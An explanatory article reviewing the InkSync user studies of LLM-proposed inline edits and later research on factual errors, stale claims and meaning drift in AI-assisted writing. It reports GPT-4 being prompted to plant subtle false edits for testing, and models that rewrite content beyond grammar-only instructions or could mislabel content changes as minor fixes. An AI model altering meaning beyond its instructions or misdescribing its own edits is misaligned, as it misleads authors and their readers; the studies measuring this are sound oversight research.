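# The InkSync user studies of verifiable text editing with language models (Laban and colleagues, UIST 2024)

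## Executable edits: how InkSync differs from editing in a chat window

InkSync is a text editor in which a large language model (LLM) proposes small changes inside the document, and the author accepts or dismisses them one at a time. Philippe Laban, Jesse Vig, Caiming Xiong and Chien-Sheng Wu of Salesforce AI Research designed it with Marti Hearst of UC Berkeley. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes the editor and two user studies of it. The first study measured how well people edited with InkSync, and the second measured how many of the model's factual errors they caught. Both used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

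The preprint went online on 27 September 2023. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2024), the conference version, also under that title, came out a year later as a 23-page article at UIST, a symposium on user interface software. According to SIGCHI's *UIST 2024* page, the symposium met in Pittsburgh from 13 to 16 October 2024.

### The trouble with a whole new draft

A chatbot asked to make an email more formal will usually return the entire email, rewritten, with no list of the changes. The writer can either compare the two versions line by line and copy the good changes over by hand, or accept the whole new version, including any changes they didn't ask for. Rewriting requests are common. Laban and colleagues cite OpenAI's usage statistics for GPT-3, in which rewriting made up 6.6% of requests, ahead of summarizing at 4.2%.

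To see how people cope with editing in a chat window, the team posted six multiple-choice questions on a messaging platform for US knowledge workers. Sixty-four unpaid volunteers answered: 39% were engineers, 29% worked in business roles such as accounting, 18% in sales and 14% in technical writing. Four in five used chatbots for editing, but mostly for a minority of their documents, and only 8% used them for most of their editing. When the model returned a new version, 86% merged parts of it into their own draft by hand, 39% sometimes asked the model for further changes, and 17% copied the new version whole (respondents could apparently choose more than one answer). About 60% checked the model's information with an outside tool, such as a search engine, before using it.

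The 17% is the striking number for anyone interested in oversight, but it rests on roughly ten people describing their own habits. Not everyone will admit to copying a draft unread, so the true share could well be higher. The preprint warns that the results may not hold outside a professional US population.

The team recruited participants for the two user studies from the survey's respondents and from people whom early participants referred. The people who later caught or missed the model's errors were therefore office workers and their contacts, many of whom already edited with chatbots. The team paid everyone $36 an hour. Salesforce had no institutional review board, so a member of its ethics committee reviewed the study designs.

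### What an edit consists of

An *executable edit* is a proposed replacement for one exact passage. The model writes it in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and the editor turns it into something the author can click. The preprint's example corrects the sentence "Lets plan a trip too Paris."

| Field | Value in the example | What the editor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `original_text` | Lets plan a trip too Paris. | Looks for exactly this string in the draft |
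| `replace_text` | Let's plan a trip to Paris. | Inserts this string if the author accepts |
| `component` | marker_TYPO | Chooses an underline that shows which part of InkSync made the edit |
| `replace_all` | 0 | At 0, marks only the first match; at 1, marks every match as a suggestion |
| `new_info` | 0 | At 1, marks the edit as adding information that the document did not contain |

The model itself fills in the last field, and InkSync's warnings depend on it.

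Once the editor has found the original sentence, it works out which words differ. For this it uses the Levenshtein algorithm, which finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Write D(i, j) for that number when comparing the first i words of the original with the first j words of the replacement. In the textbook version,

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

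where c is 0 if the i-th word of the original matches the j-th word of the replacement, and 1 if it does not. Both sentences here have six words. Four match, so the distance is 2: "Lets" against "Let's" and "too" against "to". The author sees the two wrong words struck out in red and the corrections in green, either in the running text or in a small overlay, depending on the chosen view. Hovering over the passage opens a menu with Accept and Dismiss. Accepting swaps the whole original string for the replacement, dismissing leaves it alone, and in both cases the coloring disappears.

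The match must be exact because InkSync uses the quoted original text to locate each edit. If the model misquotes the draft by even a comma, InkSync discards the edit rather than applying it to the closest match. If the author keeps typing while the model is working, the author's current text takes precedence, and InkSync logs any suggestion whose original string is gone as "implicitly dismissed". Insertions also require quoted text. To add a sentence about eye color after "a double helix.", for example, the model has to quote those words and repeat them in the replacement, followed by the new sentence. In early trials, GPT-4 produced invalid JSON in roughly 2–5% of cases. When this happens, the author gets an error message suggesting that they try again.

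The designers wanted edits to be small, so that an author could accept one change and reject the next. They also wanted each edit to include some surrounding text, because "trip too" changed to "trip to" is easier to understand than "too" changed to "to". The surrounding text also helps the editor find the right place. When `replace_all` is 0, the editor marks only the first match, and the first "too" in a draft may be correct.

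These two wishes conflict, as the Paris example shows. The edit spans a full sentence and makes two corrections with one click, so an author who wanted only one of them would have to accept both and undo the other by hand. That is fine for typos, but it would matter more if the same edit combined a harmless change of tone with a doubtful fact.

### Four ways to get an edit

All four of InkSync's components produce edits in this format. They differ in what sets them off.

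In *Chat*, the author types a message about the document. The model replies in the chat panel and, if the message calls for changes, places edits in the text. In the user studies, a single message produced 0 to 14 edits. The author can review them one by one or press "Accept All" under the chat. That button is convenient, but because one click can accept a dozen changes, it brings back some of the temptation the design was meant to remove.

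With *Comment*, the author selects a passage and opens a conversation about it. They can then write "Let's add more details" without explaining that the request concerns the end of the fifth paragraph. The resulting edits concentrate on the selected words and the text around them.

*Markers* are background checkers that run periodically without a request from the author. Each proposes one kind of edit, such as typo corrections or a more professional tone ("Hey Paul" becomes "Dear Paul"). An author can hide a marker, rerun it, or create a new one by writing a name and description, which InkSync passes to the model.

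*Brainstorm* also starts from a selected passage, but it returns a drop-down menu of three to five alternative wordings. InkSync has this feature because it otherwise shows only one suggestion for any stretch of text, keeping the newer when two overlap. This makes it awkward to compare five headlines, for example.

The author can also open a Comment or a Brainstorm by typing square brackets around some words. If InkSync classifies the words as an instruction, such as "[add more detail here]", it opens a Comment. If it classifies them as part of the text, such as "a [very pretty] place", it opens a Brainstorm.

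Several older tools resemble InkSync. Autocomplete, the most common form of machine help in earlier research on co-writing, continues a text from where the author stopped, whereas an executable edit can change any existing passage. Grammar checkers such as Grammarly closely resemble Markers, but their developers fix the list of things to check. Tracked changes in Microsoft Word look most similar, with their strikeouts and colored insertions, but they were developed to record how human authors change a document. InkSync labels each proposed edit with the component that made it and whether it adds information. It also tracks which text in the latest version came from the model, so that someone can audit that text later.

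InkSync set out to replace whole-draft rewriting, but the practice has persisted. On 3 October 2024, ten days before UIST opened, OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) announced a version of ChatGPT that moved editing into a separate window beside the conversation. Users could edit the text directly, highlight a section for the model to work on, ask for inline suggestions and restore earlier versions. But OpenAI had trained the model to make targeted edits when the user selected text and otherwise to favor rewrites, so at launch Canvas still sometimes returned a whole new draft.

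### When each edit is right and the document is wrong

An executable edit makes a local change easy to judge, but it doesn't ensure that the whole document stays coherent. In one example from InkSync's Chat prompt, the document is a single sentence stating that elephants are the largest terrestrial species, and the user asks for a different animal and a different fact. The sample answer contains two edits, "Elephants" to "Whales" and "terrestrial" to "aquatic". The sentence is correct if the user accepts both, but accepting only the first leaves the false claim that whales are the largest terrestrial species. InkSync cannot link the two edits, and it does not pass on to the model which suggestions the user accepted or rejected.

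Both halves are at least visible here. An outdated claim is harder to catch when it is elsewhere in the document and the model has proposed no edit to it. It has no underline, so even a person who carefully reviews every suggestion will never be led to it.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) measures how often models fail to update such claims. Kruthof generated synthetic research papers from a graph of facts, so it is known in advance which sentences depend on which fact. In one paper, an edit changes the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. Sentences that repeat the number 215 are easy to find. But the paper also calls its benchmark "neither tiny nor sprawling" and mentions "a few hundred items". These phrases don't suit 80 documents, and they are harder to find because they don't contain the number that changed.

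Kruthof's main score is the share of dependent sentences that an editing system correctly revises. Systems scored almost perfectly where the sentence repeated the number or a standard label such as "medium-scale". On the 461 hard cases, where the wording was looser, five LLM systems scored between 14.8% and 70.5%. The set has 122 editing tasks, so the best system left about one stale claim per task and the weakest about three. The best model, a version of Claude Opus, scored lower (55.5%) when it wrote a plan before editing. Another LLM judged most of the hard cases, and in a small check its verdicts on them agreed closely with those of a human rater (κ = 0.871, where 1 is perfect agreement).

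Those scores come from systems that returned the full manuscript. Kruthof also tested a format closer to InkSync's, in which the model returns only the sentences it has rewritten. On a mixed set that included the easy cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 revised 77.3% of dependent sentences in this format, barely more than mechanical find-and-replace (75.0%). GPT-5 mini, which returned the full text, revised 90.4%. Because the models differ as well as the formats, this is only weak evidence that piecemeal editing makes dependencies easier to overlook.

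Kruthof used a classifier to search 199 recent papers on language technology and found qualitative claims that rest on a number in 74 of them (37.2%). The problem could therefore arise in real papers, but the count doesn't measure how often revisions make such claims wrong.

Later results on an easier kind of document look better. Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, tested six small or open-weight models on itineraries, invoices, project schedules and similar records, which they had to correct by issuing structured patches much like InkSync's edits. Given the record and the conversation that had produced it, the models made every necessary change correctly, and no others, in 68.3% to 93.0% of cases. They failed mostly by changing too little. Sampling several answers and choosing among them helped, as did access to the earlier conversation, where some of the dependencies had been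 set up.

Another remedy is to keep a map of which parts of a document depend on which others. *LEDGER* (2026) describes an editing system that does this. In its example, the bound in a paper's theorem changes from one that grows with log n to a constant. A local edit would correct the theorem but miss six references to the old result. The system finds all six while reading about 12% of the document. This is the developers' own example, and it doesn't measure how often the method succeeds.

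InkSync's user studies were unlikely to expose the problem, since the texts were only 100 to 400 words long and an author could reread a whole email in a minute or two. In a longer document, Markers would be the natural safeguard. An author could write one that underlines claims at odds with the rest of the text, so that stale claims no longer go unmarked. But this Marker would depend on the same ability that Kruthof found lacking, so a page without underlines would still be weak evidence that nothing had gone stale.

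## Editing accuracy: what the first study measured

In Study 1, office workers edited sales emails for a fictional travel agency. The study compared InkSync's components with each other, with editing by hand and with an ordinary language-model chat box. It left out Warn, Verify and Audit, the safeguards against false information, so the finished emails also indicate roughly how many factual errors people let through when nothing prompts them to check.

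### Six versions of the editor

Participants worked unsupervised for about 20 minutes, in three six-minute editing sessions and a two-minute survey. Each session began with a one-minute slide deck on the available tools, followed by five minutes to edit a template email to suit a named recipient, a destination and a type of customer. For example, one participant might promote Egypt to a parent with two children aged 6 to 10, and then Singapore to a retiree with limited mobility.

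Participants had to make the email sound professional and add suggestions that suited the destination and the customer. The templates needed a lot of editing. One includes the lines "Are you tired and wanna go on a vacation?" and "Dont miss out on this fantastc opportunity!"

Each participant used three of six versions of the editor. The team randomized which three, in what order, and with which tasks. Because nobody watched the sessions, the team built controls into the software. The editor disabled browser extensions such as Grammarly and blocked pastes longer than 50 characters. After five minutes on a task, it displayed a warning, but participants could continue to a sensible stopping point. Fewer than 10% spent more than six minutes on a task.

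The paste limit was meant to keep out text from search engines and other chatbots, but it may also have made the chat-box version harder to use than ChatGPT in another browser tab, where a person can copy a whole paragraph or even the whole draft at once. Laban and colleagues mention no exception for the chat-box version. If there was none, its users had to retype most suggested sentences or paste them in pieces, and any comparison with them is biased in favor of executable edits.

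### Language errors and recommendations

The team gave each finished email two scores. The first is the number of typos, grammatical errors and informal phrases left in it. The second is the number of recommendations specific to the destination or the customer, such as the Eiffel Tower for a trip to Paris, or the restaurant Le Bernardin for a food lover going to New York. GPT-4 first labeled the roughly two hundred emails, and the team then reviewed all its labels by hand.

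| Version | Tools available | Language faults left (lower is better) | Tailored recommendations (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | None | 12.9 ± 0.8 | 2.9 ± 0.5 |
| Non-executable chat | A chat box; the model cannot place edits in the draft | 12.8 ± 0.7 | 4.3 ± 0.7 |
| Markers | Background checkers for typos and for professional and formal tone | 7.0 ± 0.7 | 1.5 ± 0.3 |
| Localized | Comment and Brainstorm | 12.0 ± 0.8 | 5.1 ± 0.6 |
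| Chat | A chat that places executable edits in the draft | 11.6 ± 0.9 | 5.5 ± 0.8 |
| Four-component | All four InkSync components | 5.2 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 0.6 |

These are averages per email. The figure after each ± is the standard error, which indicates how much the average would vary between samples of participants.

The clearest result is for Markers. Emails written with the two versions that had Markers kept about half as many language errors as the rest, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if Markers made no difference (p < 0.01). Participants could have had Chat do much the same job by typing "fix all the typos", but apparently few did. In the 60 Chat conversations that the team analyzed, 36% of participants' messages requested an edit, 41% sought information, and the rest were small talk such as "thanks". Markers ran automatically, which probably explains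 much of their advantage.

GPT-4 both proposed the Markers' corrections and made the first count of the faults that remained, so it could miss the same informal phrase both times. Laban and colleagues expect labeling errors to be similar across the six versions, but this kind of error would favor Markers. Still, because people reviewed the labels, it seems unlikely to have produced a gap of about six faults per email.

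Emails had more recommendations when users could converse with a model. The four versions that allowed this averaged 4.3 to 5.5 recommendations per email, compared with 2.9 for manual editing and 1.5 for Markers alone (p < 0.01). One of the four was a plain chat box, so the gain doesn't depend on executable edits.

The most direct test of InkSync's central idea is the comparison between a chat that could place edits in the draft and one that could not. With the executable version, participants left 1.2 fewer faults and added 1.2 more recommendations on average, but neither difference was significant. A rough 95% interval for the extra recommendations, based on the standard errors, runs from about −0.9 to 3.3, which is consistent with both a useful gain and no gain. The team nevertheless describes these scores as "confirming that executable edits enable efficient integration of suggestions".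 The differences are too uncertain to confirm this, so the evidence for efficiency has to come from the speed measurements.

### Speed, preferences and variety

Every few seconds, the software recorded how many characters separated the current draft from the original template. By this measure, people with the non-executable chat were the slowest (p < 0.05), behind even those who typed everything themselves. Versions with executable edits were faster than manual editing (p < 0.01), and the four-component version was the fastest (p < 0.05). The executable versions were faster even though Chat took an average of 6.5 seconds to respond and a round of Markers took 15.8.

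The ordering makes sense, since people with a chat box had to split their attention between the conversation and the draft. But the measure captures how quickly a text changes, so one click that inserts a long sentence counts as a large change even if the sentence is bad. The paste limit would also have slowed the chat-box users further. The speed results are statistically weaker than the main results on the two scores. When the team reran its tests on random subsets of participants, 8 people were enough to show the effect of Markers on language faults and 16 to show the effect of conversation on recommendations, while the speed differences needed 45 to 50.

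Participants ranked the three versions they had used. Manual editing and the non-executable chat ranked lowest (p < 0.01). The four-component version and Chat ranked highest, with no significant difference between them. The non-executable chat may have ranked low because its suggestions were harder to integrate. Its users rated ease of integration at 3.2 out of 5 on average, while every version with executable edits scored at least 4.0. They rated its suggestions about as helpful as those of the other versions (4.1).

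Comment, which attaches a conversation to a selected passage, had a limited effect on the ratings. Its conversations were more focused than those in Chat, averaging 3.0 messages rather than 8.6, and 73% of its replies proposed exactly one edit, compared with 39% in Chat. But participants found it no easier to specify where they wanted an edit. Laban and colleagues suspect that the emails were too short for this to matter.

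The model's help came with some loss of variety in the recommendations. The team grouped the recommendations by hand and counted how many emails each appeared in. For Egypt, the pyramids of Giza were common (five or more emails), Luxor Temple was uncommon (two to four) and El Tahrir Square in Cairo was unique (one). Manual editing and Markers had the highest proportions of unique recommendations. The team takes this as a sign that conversing with the model lowered people's creativity, and notes that research on argumentative essays had found something similar.

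That is plausible, since many people were asking one model about the same five destinations. But the team reports no significance test, and the proportion can mislead because, going by the averages, about four-fifths of all recommendations came from the conversational versions. An idea typical of GPT-4 therefore had many more chances to appear twice than an idea typical of people working alone.

### Factual errors

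The team also looked for recommendations that were wrong for the destination or the customer. It sorted the errors into three types and rated each as minor or major.

| Type | Minor errors | Major errors | Minor example | Major example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 24 | 3 | A warning that one delay could cost the customer the adventure | A claim that New York's schools are creating the scientists of the future |
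| Wrong for the customer | 18 | 6 | Snails for a family with children aged 6 to 10 | Cycling for a retiree with limited mobility |
| Wrong about the destination | 11 | 13 | Paris as a budget-friendly city | Swimming at Iguazu Falls, where it is forbidden |

Some of these errors are matters of judgment. A pushy sales line isn't exactly false, and some children do eat snails. The categories also overlap, since the team gives the affordability of Paris as an example of overselling in one place and of a destination error in another. The major destination errors are the most clear-cut, and they could spoil a holiday. Another of them sent the customer to a zoo that had closed permanently in 2017.

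Laban and colleagues report that 28% of emails contained a minor error and 12% a major one. These percentages match the total numbers of minor and major errors, 53 and 22, divided by the 192 emails. If any email had more than one error of the same severity, the true share of emails with an error of that severity is lower.

Major errors appeared in 14.8% of emails from the conversational versions, against 6% from manual editing and Markers. The first figure appears to be an average of four rounded percentages; pooling the emails gives 18 in 126 (14.3%) against 4 in 66 (6.1%). The team treats this as evidence that the model's recommendations led people to include more major errors, but reports no significance test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives p ≈ 0.10. Even this overstates the evidence, because the test treats the emails as independent when each person edited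 three.

The four-component version had three major errors in 35 emails and manual editing had three in 34, or 9% each. The Chat version had five in 30 (17%), although its users could consult the same model as users of the four-component version. With counts this small, one error more or less changes a version's rate by about three percentage points, so the four-component version's lower rate may be due to chance.

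Emails from the conversational versions also contained more recommendations, and so more chances for error. Multiplying the average number of recommendations by the number of emails gives roughly 620 for the conversational versions and 150 for the other two. The rate of major errors was therefore about 2.9 per hundred recommendations with a conversation and 2.7 without. On these numbers, GPT-4's suggestions were hardly less reliable than people's own, but customers would still get more errors per email because each email contained more recommendations.

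The comparison between the two chats matters most for oversight. Non-executable chat had five major errors in 29 emails and executable chat had five in 30, or 17% in both cases. Executable chat had more minor errors (15 against 6), though this is one comparison picked from many. Its users felt as much in control of the editing as people who typed everything themselves (4.3 out of 5 in both cases). Highlighting a change shows people exactly what will go into the document, but not whether the information is accurate, such as whether Iguazu Falls is a good place to swim. This problem led to Study 2.

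All these counts are lower bounds. GPT-4 listed possible errors in each email, and the team checked the list by hand. Only about one in five listed items was a real error, and the team never reviewed errors that GPT-4 failed to list. The team expects the number of missed errors to be similar across versions, but there is reason to doubt this. A model with wrong information about whether a museum is open may suggest visiting it and later fail to flag the suggestion as an error. The conversational versions could therefore have more undetected errors than the others.

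### How many people, and what kind

The number of participants is uncertain. Laban and colleagues report that 55 people took part and that they excluded three who had worked during an OpenAI outage. At three emails each, the remaining 52 would have produced 156, but the error analysis covers 192, which would take 64 people. The stated number of participants per version, 29 to 35, fits the larger total, and one of the preference tests is reported with 65 participants. The team may have kept recruiting without updating the headcount everywhere, but that is a guess. Laban and colleagues posted only one version of the preprint, but the conference version, listed in dblp's *37th UIST 2024* (2024), may give a corrected count.

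The discrepancy in participant numbers doesn't undermine the large effects, which showed up with 8 or 16 people. It matters more for the finding that chat-box users were slowest, which needed 50 participants to reach significance, so 52 is barely enough and 64 leaves a comfortable margin.

Laban and colleagues acknowledge limits on how widely the results might apply. Like the survey, the study drew mostly on US knowledge workers, and documents longer than these emails might give different results. The sessions were also short. Over weeks or months, people might use the tools differently. They might learn what the model tends to get wrong, or they might stop checking.

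The study is also limited because it used only GPT-4. OpenAI kept updating the model under the same name, so nobody can repeat the study under exactly the same conditions. The error rates describe GPT-4 as it was in 2023 and are a poor guide to how often a current model would make errors such as recommending a closed zoo. Study 2 depended less on GPT-4's natural error rate because the team deliberately made the model propose false edits.

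## Preventing errors: warnings and checks while editing

GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish true claims from false ones in 2023, as its many false alarms in the Study 1 error check showed, so an editor could not use it to withhold only the false claims. Laban and colleagues therefore based InkSync's first safeguard, Warn, on the easier task of detecting information that is not in the author's draft. For example, a model may be able to detect that the draft never mentioned a zoo even if it can't determine whether the zoo is still open.

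### Flagging what is new

InkSync prompts the model to set a new-information flag on every edit. The flag is 1 if the edit adds any new information and 0 if it only makes a change such as fixing spelling or rewording something the draft already states. When the flag is 1, the menu with Accept and Dismiss also shows a notice that the edit contains "new unverified information".

To test the flag, the team randomly drew 100 edits with each label from the more than 12,000 that the model had suggested in the two studies. They shuffled the edits, hid the model's labels and assigned their own. Their labels matched the model's on 195 of the 200 edits, or 97.5%. They describe the other five as borderline, such as a change from a dream vacation to a "gastronomic adventure".

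Agreement on 195 of 200 edits is a good result, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99%. The most serious errors are unflagged edits that add information, because the author gets no warning about them. Laban and colleagues don't report how many of the five disagreements were errors of this kind. If all five were, 5% of unflagged edits would add information without a warning. Many of the unflagged edits were probably typo corrections, which are easy to label, so the check is weak evidence of accuracy on rewordings that happen to change a fact.

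An edit can also make a sentence false without adding anything. Suppose an email promises a tour with all meals except lunch. An edit that shortens this to "all meals" only removes words, so a model could reasonably label it 0, but the customer will now expect lunch.

Rewording can do similar damage. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay. One set of instructions asked only for grammar fixes that left the content alone. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. It also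 reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which undercut the student's reason for caution.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the essays before and after revision using sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits, and mostly in the same direction. The size of this shift does not measure how many sentences the models falsified, because embeddings also respond to style, and because some of the expert feedback concerned content, which gave the models mixed instructions. In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and heavy users of a model wrote neutral essays nearly 70% more often. But these people chose how much to rely on the model, so their essays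 might have differed anyway.

InkSync's flag might catch some of these changes. The elephant example in its prompt labels the change from "terrestrial" to "aquatic" as new information, which demonstrates that a small substitution can count. But a model that reverses a comparison while fixing grammar will probably label the edit as a grammar fix. Laban and colleagues did not test such cases separately.

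A suggestion can also be true but wrong for the customer who receives it. For example, InkSync should flag an edit that recommends cycling in Singapore, and a web search would confirm that cycling is popular there, but it is still bad advice for a retiree with limited mobility. About a third of the errors the team found in Study 1 were of this type. A warning might make the author think about the customer, but it doesn't indicate that the suggestion may be unsuitable for that person.

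Warn also flags new information whether it is true or false. In the conversational versions of Study 1, the team found about one major error for every 34 recommendations. If every recommendation had come with a warning, many people would presumably have learned to click past them.

### From a warning to a web search

Verify, the second safeguard, helps the author check a flagged edit. When the author clicks the Verify button, which sits alongside Accept and Dismiss, the model lists search queries for checking the new information in a panel beside the document. Each query opens a Google search in a new browser tab, where the author can refine it or read further. The author can then label the edit "Verified", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure" in InkSync, and accept or dismiss it. The label is optional and doesn't determine whether the edit is accepted. An author might accept an edit but label it "Incorrect"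 as a reminder to fix it later.

The model suggests search queries, and the person uses the results to decide whether a claim is true. This avoids relying on the model's assessment of its own claim, but the model still determines which part of the claim is searched. If an edit recommends a real restaurant but gives the wrong city, a query with only the restaurant's name may return results that seem to confirm the claim. A hurried reader might not notice that the address in those results is in a different city.

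Participants in Study 2 started more than 500 checks. The model offered between one and six queries per check, 2.6 on average. Participants opened at least one query in 94% of checks, and 1.67 on average. A check took 44 seconds on average, from clicking Verify to assigning a label, and 80% took less than a minute.

These figures mostly describe people auditing a finished email, with instructions to check all of the model's text. During editing, participants started only 2.1 checks each, or about 74 for 35 people. The remaining 425 or more checks would come to about 12 per person in a five-minute audit. At 44 seconds each, 12 checks would take almost nine minutes, so people probably had several open at once, or the count includes participants the team left out of the main analysis.

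In the closing survey, participants rated the warnings 4.0 out of 5 for usefulness and the search queries 4.3 for helpfulness. They rated the queries lower for sufficiency (3.8), but the difference was not statistically significant. 85% said they could verify most or all of the edits with the suggested queries. This is encouraging, but people who stop at a misleading search result will also think they have verified the edit.

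### How Study 2 planted errors

The team recruited 35 participants for Study 2 in the same way as for Study 1, starting 16 days after Study 1 ended. Participants again edited sales emails for the fictional travel agency, in three six-minute tasks followed by a short survey. The team removed Markers, Comment and Brainstorm, so all suggestions came through Chat. It also replaced Paris, New York and the other destinations with Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which Americans were likely to know less well and so would have to ask the model about.

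GPT-4 made too few errors naturally for a study of this size. According to Laban's conference tutorial slides, *Human-Centered NLP* (2024), errors occurred in only 15–30% of documents, so some participants would never have encountered one. The team therefore wrote a *perturbed prompt*, which instructed the model to introduce subtle factual errors and included examples from the major errors of Study 1. Chat alternated between the normal and perturbed prompts with each reply, which was intended to make about half of all proposed edits false.

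The errors were meant to be easy to check with a search but not obvious to an American office worker. The origin of the dish nasi goreng is a suitable topic for such an error, but the preprint's other example, a claim that sushi was invented in New York, is obviously false. The team confirmed by hand that the perturbed prompt produced false edits but did not rate how hard those edits were to spot.

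In Task 1, participants edited an email without Warn or Verify. In Task 2, they edited another email with both. In Task 3, they audited an email from one of the first two tasks.

### A quarter fewer errors, not 44%

The main measure is the *prevention rate*, the share of false proposed edits that the participant kept out of the final email.

| Average per participant | Task 1: no support | Task 2: Warn and Verify |
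|---|---|---|
| Messages in the chat | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Accurate edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| False edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Checks started | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| False edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Prevention rate | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The last row follows from the figures above it:

prevention rate = 1 − (false edits accepted ÷ false edits suggested).

The prevention rate is 1 − 2.3/3.0, or about 23%, for Task 1 and 1 − 1.7/3.1, or about 45%, for Task 2. The Task 2 figure is slightly above the reported 43.5%, probably because the averages are rounded. Laban and colleagues describe the improvement as almost a doubling, which is correct for the prevention rate. The improvement is statistically significant (p < 0.05).

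The number of false claims per email, which is what matters to the recipient, fell by about 26%, from 2.3 to 1.7. The share of false edits that people accepted fell by the same proportion, from 76.6% to 56.5%.

The preprint's introduction instead states that verification reduced the number of inaccurate edits accepted into the document by 44%. This appears to be the Task 2 prevention rate, which is the share of false edits that people kept out with support, including those they would have kept out anyway. A real 44% reduction would have brought the number of accepted errors down to about 1.3, so quoting the introduction's figure greatly overstates the benefit.

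Participants still accepted more than half of the false edits, even with a warning on the screen and a search one click away. The simplest explanation is that the checks worked but participants made too few of them, and a rough calculation is consistent with this. Participants checked an average of 2.1 of the 6.2 edits they received, so if they chose at random, they checked about one of the three false edits. If every check exposed the error, and participants accepted unchecked false edits as often as in Task 1, they would have accepted about 1.6 false edits each, close to the observed 1.7. Other explanations also fit, such as participants choosing well what to check but misjudging the results.

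Participants also had little time. Checking all 6.2 edits at 44 seconds each would have taken about four and a half minutes of a five-minute editing task. People with more time might check more, but office workers who use a chatbot to save time may not want to spend most of the saved time on searches.

### Other reasons the rate could have risen

The order of the two editing tasks might explain some of the improvement, though differences between people can't, because every participant did both tasks. The team randomized the order of the editor versions in Study 1 but doesn't report doing so in Study 2. The preprint's appendix calls the tasks "Step 1" and "Step 2", which suggests that everyone edited without support first. If so, participants had already spent one session with a model that was wrong about half the time before they saw any warnings, and some would have become suspicious without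 InkSync's help. Participants did notice problems with the model's accuracy, rating it only 3.2 out of 5 in the survey.

In the tutorial slides, Laban says the team filtered out anyone who ran no verification during the study, because they were not engaged with the task. The preprint doesn't mention this filter. The slides also give larger participant numbers for Study 1 than the preprint does, so they may describe a later round of data. If the filter did apply to the 35 participants, the results leave out people who saw the Verify button and never used it. Filtering is a sensible way to remove people who clicked through for the money, but people who never verify would also use the tool at work, so the average benefit across all users would be smaller than the reported one.

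The planted errors make the rates harder to generalize beyond the study, because people look harder for errors when errors are common. An author who has just seen thirty good suggestions will probably check the next one less carefully than a participant who has just caught the model inventing a national park. The 43.5% is best read as the rate under conditions that encouraged vigilance, though the tight time limit discouraged it. The sample was also only just large enough. When the team reran its test on random subsets, it needed 28 of the 35 participants to find a significant difference between the tasks.

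Participants always got Warn and Verify together, so Study 2 can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the searches. Research on a different kind of warning gives some reason to doubt that a notice alone does much. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about their views on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's input, which could be a full paragraph, a few bullet points or just a rating of agreement. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways.

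Writers who leave a model's paragraph unchanged may do so because they prefer it, rather than out of carelessness. Writers preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. But independent readers judged the writers' views to be more extreme in the AI-assisted paragraphs, a change most writers said they did not want.

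In a follow-up by Röttger and colleagues with 669 new writers, some saw a pop-up stating, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing between the two versions. The pop-ups had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they chose. InkSync's notice is more likely to work because it appears on a particular edit and comes with a way to check it. Röttger and colleagues also studied tone and opinion, which a search engine can't check, and their writers had nothing at stake. Still, their result makes it less likely that the words "new unverified information" alone produced the improvement.

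### Catching flaws without rejecting everything

Laban and colleagues don't report how many accurate edits people turned down, so it's hard to tell whether Warn and Verify helped people recognize false edits or just made them warier. InkSync warns about all new information, so a participant who responded by dismissing more suggestions, accurate or not, would also have a higher prevention rate. They would lose some good suggestions as a result.

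In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) reported a randomized experiment with students in a data science course at a US university. Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed: one cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal. All students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

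| Share of suggestions accepted | Clicks only | Clicks and written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |

The students who gave reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and slightly more sound ones, though the increase in sound ones was not significant. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions grew from 16 percentage points to 45, so these students had become more selective, not just less willing to accept suggestions. Students were randomly assigned to write reasons, so task order and prior suspicion can't account for the difference. However, the requirement may have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad, and it made them spend longer on the task. Tao and colleagues can't separate these effects from the effect of reasoning.

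Their experiment also bears on InkSync's design, in which the author judges each edit separately. Among students who only had to click to accept each suggestion, 31% accepted all eight. In a third group, who could accept everything with a single choice, 32% did. Separate decisions alone apparently did not make people more selective. InkSync marks the changed words within the text, which may lead authors to read edits more closely than they would in a list, but they can still easily click Accept without reading.

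Writing a reason cut the acceptance of flawed suggestions by 37%, and Warn and Verify cut it by 26%, but the two studies are too different to show that writing a reason works better than searching the web. The flaws in Tao and colleagues' study included bad logic and bad structure, which a student can spot by thinking, but someone who has never heard of a nature reserve in Madagascar can't work out its opening hours by explaining why they like the suggestion. Half of the suggestions were flawed in both studies, so neither gives a realistic rate of error in everyday use.

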